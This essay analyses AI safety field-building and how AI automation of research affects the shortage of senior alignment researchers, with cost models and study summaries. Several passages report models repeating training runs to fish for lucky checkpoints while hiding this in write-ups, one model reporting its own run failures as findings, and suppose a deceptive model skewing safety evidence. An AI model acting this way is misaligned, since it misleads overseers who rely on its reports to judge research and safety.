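The comparison would understate how useful fellowships are as a whole, because some rejected applicants get into a similar programme. It would also measure the effect only on people near the cut-off, though much of the value may come from the best few fellows. But it would replace a guess with a measurement for the least certain number in the worked example.

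Estimates of cost have the same weakness, and some also leave out salaries. A comment on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* assumes that a new researcher costs $30,000 to produce and does the equivalent of ten years' work, which gives 333 researcher-years per $1 million. The writer noted that the result depends heavily on how much time is left. With three years of work per recruit, it would be 100. Salaries of $100,000 a year would add $33 million for the 333 researcher-years, so the $1 million buys that much research only if somebody else pays the researchers.

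### Study or start work

Someone choosing between a degree and a job faces a similar trade-off, except that the person they would be training is themselves. Suppose a four-year PhD would double their research output, and their research as a student is worth half as much as what they would do in a full-time job. The degree pays off if more than six years remain when they start it. If it raises their output by only 50%, more than eight years must remain. If the thesis is of no use to AI safety, the two thresholds rise to eight and twelve years.

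Shorter training takes less time to make up for the work missed. A one-year master's degree that raises output by a quarter takes five years from its start to do so, and a three-month fellowship that raises output by a tenth takes just under three. All these calculations slightly overstate the benefit of study because they assume that people learn nothing at work. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job than by going to MATS.

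On Kidd's central estimate, about six and a half years remained in December 2026. With that much time, a PhD on a useful topic is roughly worth the years it takes, and an unrelated one is hard to justify as preparation for alignment research. Kidd also advises concentrating on scenarios before 2033, which strengthens the case for starting work now. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, would also rather prepare for an early date and have some time left over.

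People who expect such AI to be decades away have good reason to follow Ord's advice and get the degree early. Labenz asked whether someone who expected it only in 2063 would be isolated in the field. Kidd said there was plenty of room for research that looks likely to take decades, partly because AI might help finish it much sooner. That possibility may give even people who expect such AI soon a reason to work on slow projects.

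The calculation assumes that the person could get a useful job now. Many people can't, and the field loses almost nothing if they spend a year studying. A PhD can also provide a salary and a supervisor, both of which are scarce elsewhere. But it isn't essential, since only a fifth of the 2024 respondents had one.

The respondents made different choices. One planned to stay in graduate school because it offered experience and research that could be useful fairly soon. Another MATS alumnus was about to pause a PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic. Pausing is a sensible compromise for anyone unsure how much time is left, as long as the university will take them back.

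### Recruits who build more capable AI

Some recruits end up making AI more powerful, and if enough do, field-building could do more harm than good. MATS acknowledged this objection in 2023, along with the worries that recruitment was producing more researchers than there were jobs for and filling the field with people who deferred too much to others.

The published shares are small but inconsistent. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents, or 1.4%, worked on AI capabilities. Two late respondents also did, which raises the share to three in 74, or 4.1%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a new model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third worked on startups meant to improve safety. Clay estimated the share for the nine fellowships at about 4.5%, or around 30 people working at frontier AI companies outside their safety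 teams.

A MATS staff member gave a much less favorable figure in the discussion of Bergal's post. Data that follow alumni over their careers show eight in safety roles for every one in capabilities, so about 11% of the two groups combined work in capabilities. This figure is probably better because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey and it includes people who changed jobs later.

Whether 11% is too many depends on how much harm each of them does. Another commenter used illustrative totals of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, ten more capabilities researchers shorten the time left by about 0.1%, and one more safety researcher adds 0.1% to the safety work done in that time. On these assumptions, the harm and benefit would cancel out if a programme sent one person into safety for every ten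 it sent into capabilities.

With the earlier factor of 20 for people who design the biggest training runs, a programme would need two people in safety for each one in capabilities to break even, and MATS's ratio is four times better. So ordinary career changes don't seem to cancel out the benefits of field-building. Like the earlier estimate for company jobs, though, this estimate counts only lost time as a harm and assumes that the safety work is useful.

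The more serious version of the objection is about a few very large effects. One commenter argued that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all exist, loosely speaking, because of earlier efforts to interest people in the risks from AI. If that is right, those efforts may have done more harm than all the fellowships have done good, and surveys of alumni would not show this.

Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm but thinks a world without the movement would have faced the same risks with less warning and preparation. That claim is hard to check, because nobody can say when these companies, or others like them, would have appeared otherwise. Bergal also expects field-building to cause much less acceleration from now on, because so many other people and so much other money have gone into AI. This argument is convincing about future recruits.

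Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it plausible, but not obvious, that field-building had done net harm so far. He would judge each programme by whether it mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to jobs where they help others understand what is happening. By that test, a fellowship that mainly supplies frontier AI companies, even if all its graduates start out on safety teams, looks worse than one that trains journalists or government testers.

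## What happens to the shortage when AI does the research

Most newcomers to alignment research start by writing code and running experiments, and AI now does much of that work. The field's talent shortage will end if AI takes over the rest of the research, but the shortage of experienced researchers could get worse if AI takes over only part of it.

### The three weeks that are left

Suppose a project takes one researcher ten weeks. The researcher spends seven weeks writing code, running experiments and analysing data, and three choosing the question, judging what the results mean and persuading colleagues to act on them. If AI does the seven weeks' work almost instantly, the project takes three weeks, and the researcher completes 3.3 times as many projects (10/3). A faster AI couldn't improve on that, because a person still has to do the other three weeks' work.

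Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more useful. In this example, AI substitutes for someone who can only run experiments, but complements someone who can do the other three weeks' work, because that person can now finish 3.3 times as many projects in the same time.

If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise at most tenfold, and at 99% the limit would be 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, distinguishes between AI that does more work with the same computing power and AI that takes over tasks only people could do before. More efficient AI would not help the researcher, since the seven weeks' work is already instant, but cutting the human part from three weeks to one and a half would double output. So people who can do the remaining work become more valuable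 as that work shrinks, until AI can do all of it.

A senior researcher with junior staff gains much less from AI than one who works alone. Suppose a project takes three weeks of senior work and seven weeks of work that juniors already do, and each junior takes up a tenth of the senior's time. The senior can then finish 2.7 projects in ten weeks with 1.9 juniors. If AI replaces the juniors and needs no supervision, the senior finishes 3.3, or 23% more. In a field short of seniors, AI could therefore eliminate most junior jobs without adding much to the field's research.

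### What models can do in research

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models in November at up to 27 hours, on tasks whose answers METR can check. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

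The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

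A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These forecasts extrapolate from benchmark scores, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. But it is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work.

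Researchers still gain a lot from better models when the goal is clear. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared two models on one task, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

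Inventing a method is harder for AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new post-training technique. They compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model's training data included that method. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the slower training of Sol's technique, and Fable's achieved almost no gain.

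Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would make their methods look better. Fable's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Two newer models didn't match the human paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, while most human attempts to invent one presumably fail. A fairer test would give several human teams the same problem and chips, and count how many succeeded. But Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found no fundamentally new method in any run of its own trials, though some models chose and ran experiments much better than others.

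Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 such tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standard for an employee, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to such a short length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

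A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. That result is partly due to how Epoch selected the tasks. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, models will always appear to fail every task on the test.

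AI companies' own figures suggest that agents already do most of the work by volume. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. That would make OpenAI 4.1 times as fast only if people would otherwise have done all of the agents' work, and cheap agents probably do plenty that nobody would have paid a person to do.

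METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a lower figure for the overall speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

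### Checking alignment research

Very little published evidence covers alignment research. The closest comes from a task in which METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is part of the daily work of alignment researchers and government testers. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where developers can automatically check answers and reward correct ones, but nobody can automatically check whether a research direction is promising.

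Someone has to check the research AI produces, and checking can use up most of the time saved. Suppose AI completes in an hour a project that would take a person ten days, and an expert needs two days to check the result. If every result is sound, the expert gets one every two days, five times as many as before. If only half are sound, each sound result takes four days of checking. If only one in five is sound, it takes ten days, as long as doing the project without AI.

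The problem is worse if the researcher can't fully trust the model. A colleague who repeats an experiment will probably catch an ordinary mistake. But a deceptive model might produce evidence that similar models are safe, with errors that all favor that conclusion. The experts who can find such errors already have too little time to supervise junior researchers.

### Seniors gain more than juniors

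In interviews MATS held with employers in late 2025, some teams at frontier AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents now built entire features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors, because they noticed when the AI's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted what it wrote and ended up with "spaghetti code" that somebody had to rewrite.

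The interviewees expected demand for juniors who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who can choose questions, deal with other people and direct AI systems. Frontier AI companies admitted that within a few years AI would largely replace the skills of Iterators, who run experiments quickly. The companies had begun looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or with some of a Connector's ability to set a new agenda.

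The direction of this forecast seems right, but the timetable may be too slow. By September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", whose work would be close to a junior researcher's. Specialists have also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

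It is less certain that choosing questions will remain a human job. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people now make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" in its research. That small share could still include nearly all the important decisions. The count may treat the choice of the next small experiment the same as the choice of a research programme, and Anthropic said Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

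### Where the next seniors would come from

Today's senior researchers mostly learned to judge experiments by running them. If employers stop hiring juniors because AI runs experiments more cheaply, each employer saves money, but the field loses its supply of future supervisors. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains may leave for a competitor.

In the earlier model, a field of 100 seniors with three juniors each grows by 24% a year. With half as many junior posts, growth falls to 13%. If the junior posts disappear and a tenth of the seniors leave each year, 73 seniors remain after three years.

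AI could also make training better. A junior who can finish three projects in the time one used to take will learn much sooner which questions were worth asking. If that cut training from three years to two, the field would grow by 20% a year even with half the junior posts. If instead twice the share of juniors became seniors, growth would return to 24%. But a junior who accepts whatever the AI produces could finish many projects and learn very little, so the benefit depends largely on whether anyone makes juniors explain their results.

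A ten-week fellowship is too short to turn a beginner into a supervisor. Funders could instead pay for junior posts that last two or three years, even though AI would do some of the work for less money. The posts are worth funding only if human supervisors will still matter when the juniors finish, which depends on how quickly AI advances.

### Chips instead of people

Some economists expect computing power to replace people as the main limit on AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. In the example, a researcher who finishes 3.3 times as many projects needs about 3.3 times as much computing power, unless the experiments get smaller or better chosen.

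*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of computing, a company uses σ% more computing per researcher. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Their formula for research input is F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K is computing power, L is labour, γ is the weight on computing and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The table shows how F changes if K stays fixed and both weights are set to one half for simplicity.

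| Value of σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58, their main estimate | 4.6 times the research input | No limit |
| 0.5, for illustration | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0, roughly their alternative estimate | No gain | No gain |

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ was estimated at 2.58. The alternative estimate assumes that research depends on the number of experiments nearly as large as the newest model. Because the newest models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. On that assumption, σ was estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

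The study can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, however many researchers it had. They acknowledge that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

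Anthropic's recent progress provides a newer test of the computing bottleneck. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling from extra AI labour rules out the strongest claims about the bottleneck. The table supports this, because with equal weights and a σ below 0.5, no amount of labour could double research input. But Davidson thinks a bottleneck could still appear later. METR saw no sign of one, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. A company that adds chips while its AI improves can also delay the bottleneck, so the doubling is weaker evidence than an experiment with fixed computing power would be.

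How much AI labour eases the shortage in alignment research depends on the project. Theory and work on small public models need little computing power, so more labour should keep producing more research. Studies of the largest models need a lot of computing power, and an extra researcher without it would add little.

Where AI can do the work well enough, organisations can buy research without hiring researchers, so the main constraint becomes funding. Each model in Epoch AI's test had 3,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $9,000 at $3 an hour, so a $100,000 salary would pay for 11 such attempts. That is poor value while the attempts produce almost nothing new. If one in ten produced a useful method, a nonprofit that now struggles to hire might prefer to spend the money on chip time, as long as it had someone who could recognise which attempt had succeeded.

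### Work that needs a person

Policy work has a different limit, because some tasks need a person even if AI can do them just as well. The law may require an official to make the decision, people may refuse to deal with a machine, or a person may have to take the blame if things go wrong.

| Post | Work AI could do | Work that needs a person | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy researcher | Search the literature and draft the report | Vouch for the findings when an official asks | Trust |
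| Bill drafter | Compare laws, write clauses and look for loopholes | Agree with legislators on what to give up | Accountability |
| Legislative adviser | Prepare a one-page briefing | Tell a senator in private that a bill is a mistake | Trust |
| Lobbyist | Research each office's record | Meet staff, make promises and keep them | Trust |
| Government tester | Run tests and read the transcripts | Decide whether a result justifies a warning | Accountability |
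| Regulator | Sort the evidence and draft a decision | Order a recall or a fine and defend it in court | Law |

Policy researchers are the most exposed, since much of their work is reading and writing. The tasks in Epoch AI's test are closer to a think tank's work than to alignment research, and the best model's score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. Lobbyists are probably the least exposed. If every group can produce an excellent briefing in minutes, congressional offices will receive far more than they can read, and a staff member's trust in a particular lobbyist will become more valuable. MATS's interviewees expected dealing with people to become a more important part of work, although few of them worked in policy.

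Some of these protections will last longer than others. A legislature can change who has the power to decide, and officials may come to trust an AI adviser that is right more often than their colleagues. Accountability is harder to transfer, because voters can punish a minister by removing them from office and a minister can punish an official by dismissing them, but neither would punish a model.

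A requirement for human approval also doesn't guarantee many jobs, because the number of experts a government needs depends on how thoroughly it wants them to check the work. One official could sign 200 AI-written findings in an eight-hour day by spending 2.4 minutes on each, which would meet the requirement without anyone having checked the work. If checking each finding properly takes two hours, the same 200 findings require 50 people for a day.

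The best AI tools for government testers come from the companies whose models they test. An agency that used Claude to judge whether Claude is safe would depend on Anthropic almost as much as if it had accepted the company's own report. A competitor's model would bring a different conflict of interest, and a freely available one might miss problems that a better model would find. The agency can compare several models' assessments, but it still needs staff who can work out which is right when they disagree.

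Junior policy staff face the same training problem as junior researchers. An aide who spends two years writing briefings also picks up the tacit knowledge that policy work depends on. If AI writes the briefings, an office may decide it can manage with one experienced adviser and no aide. It would then have nobody ready to take over when the adviser leaves.
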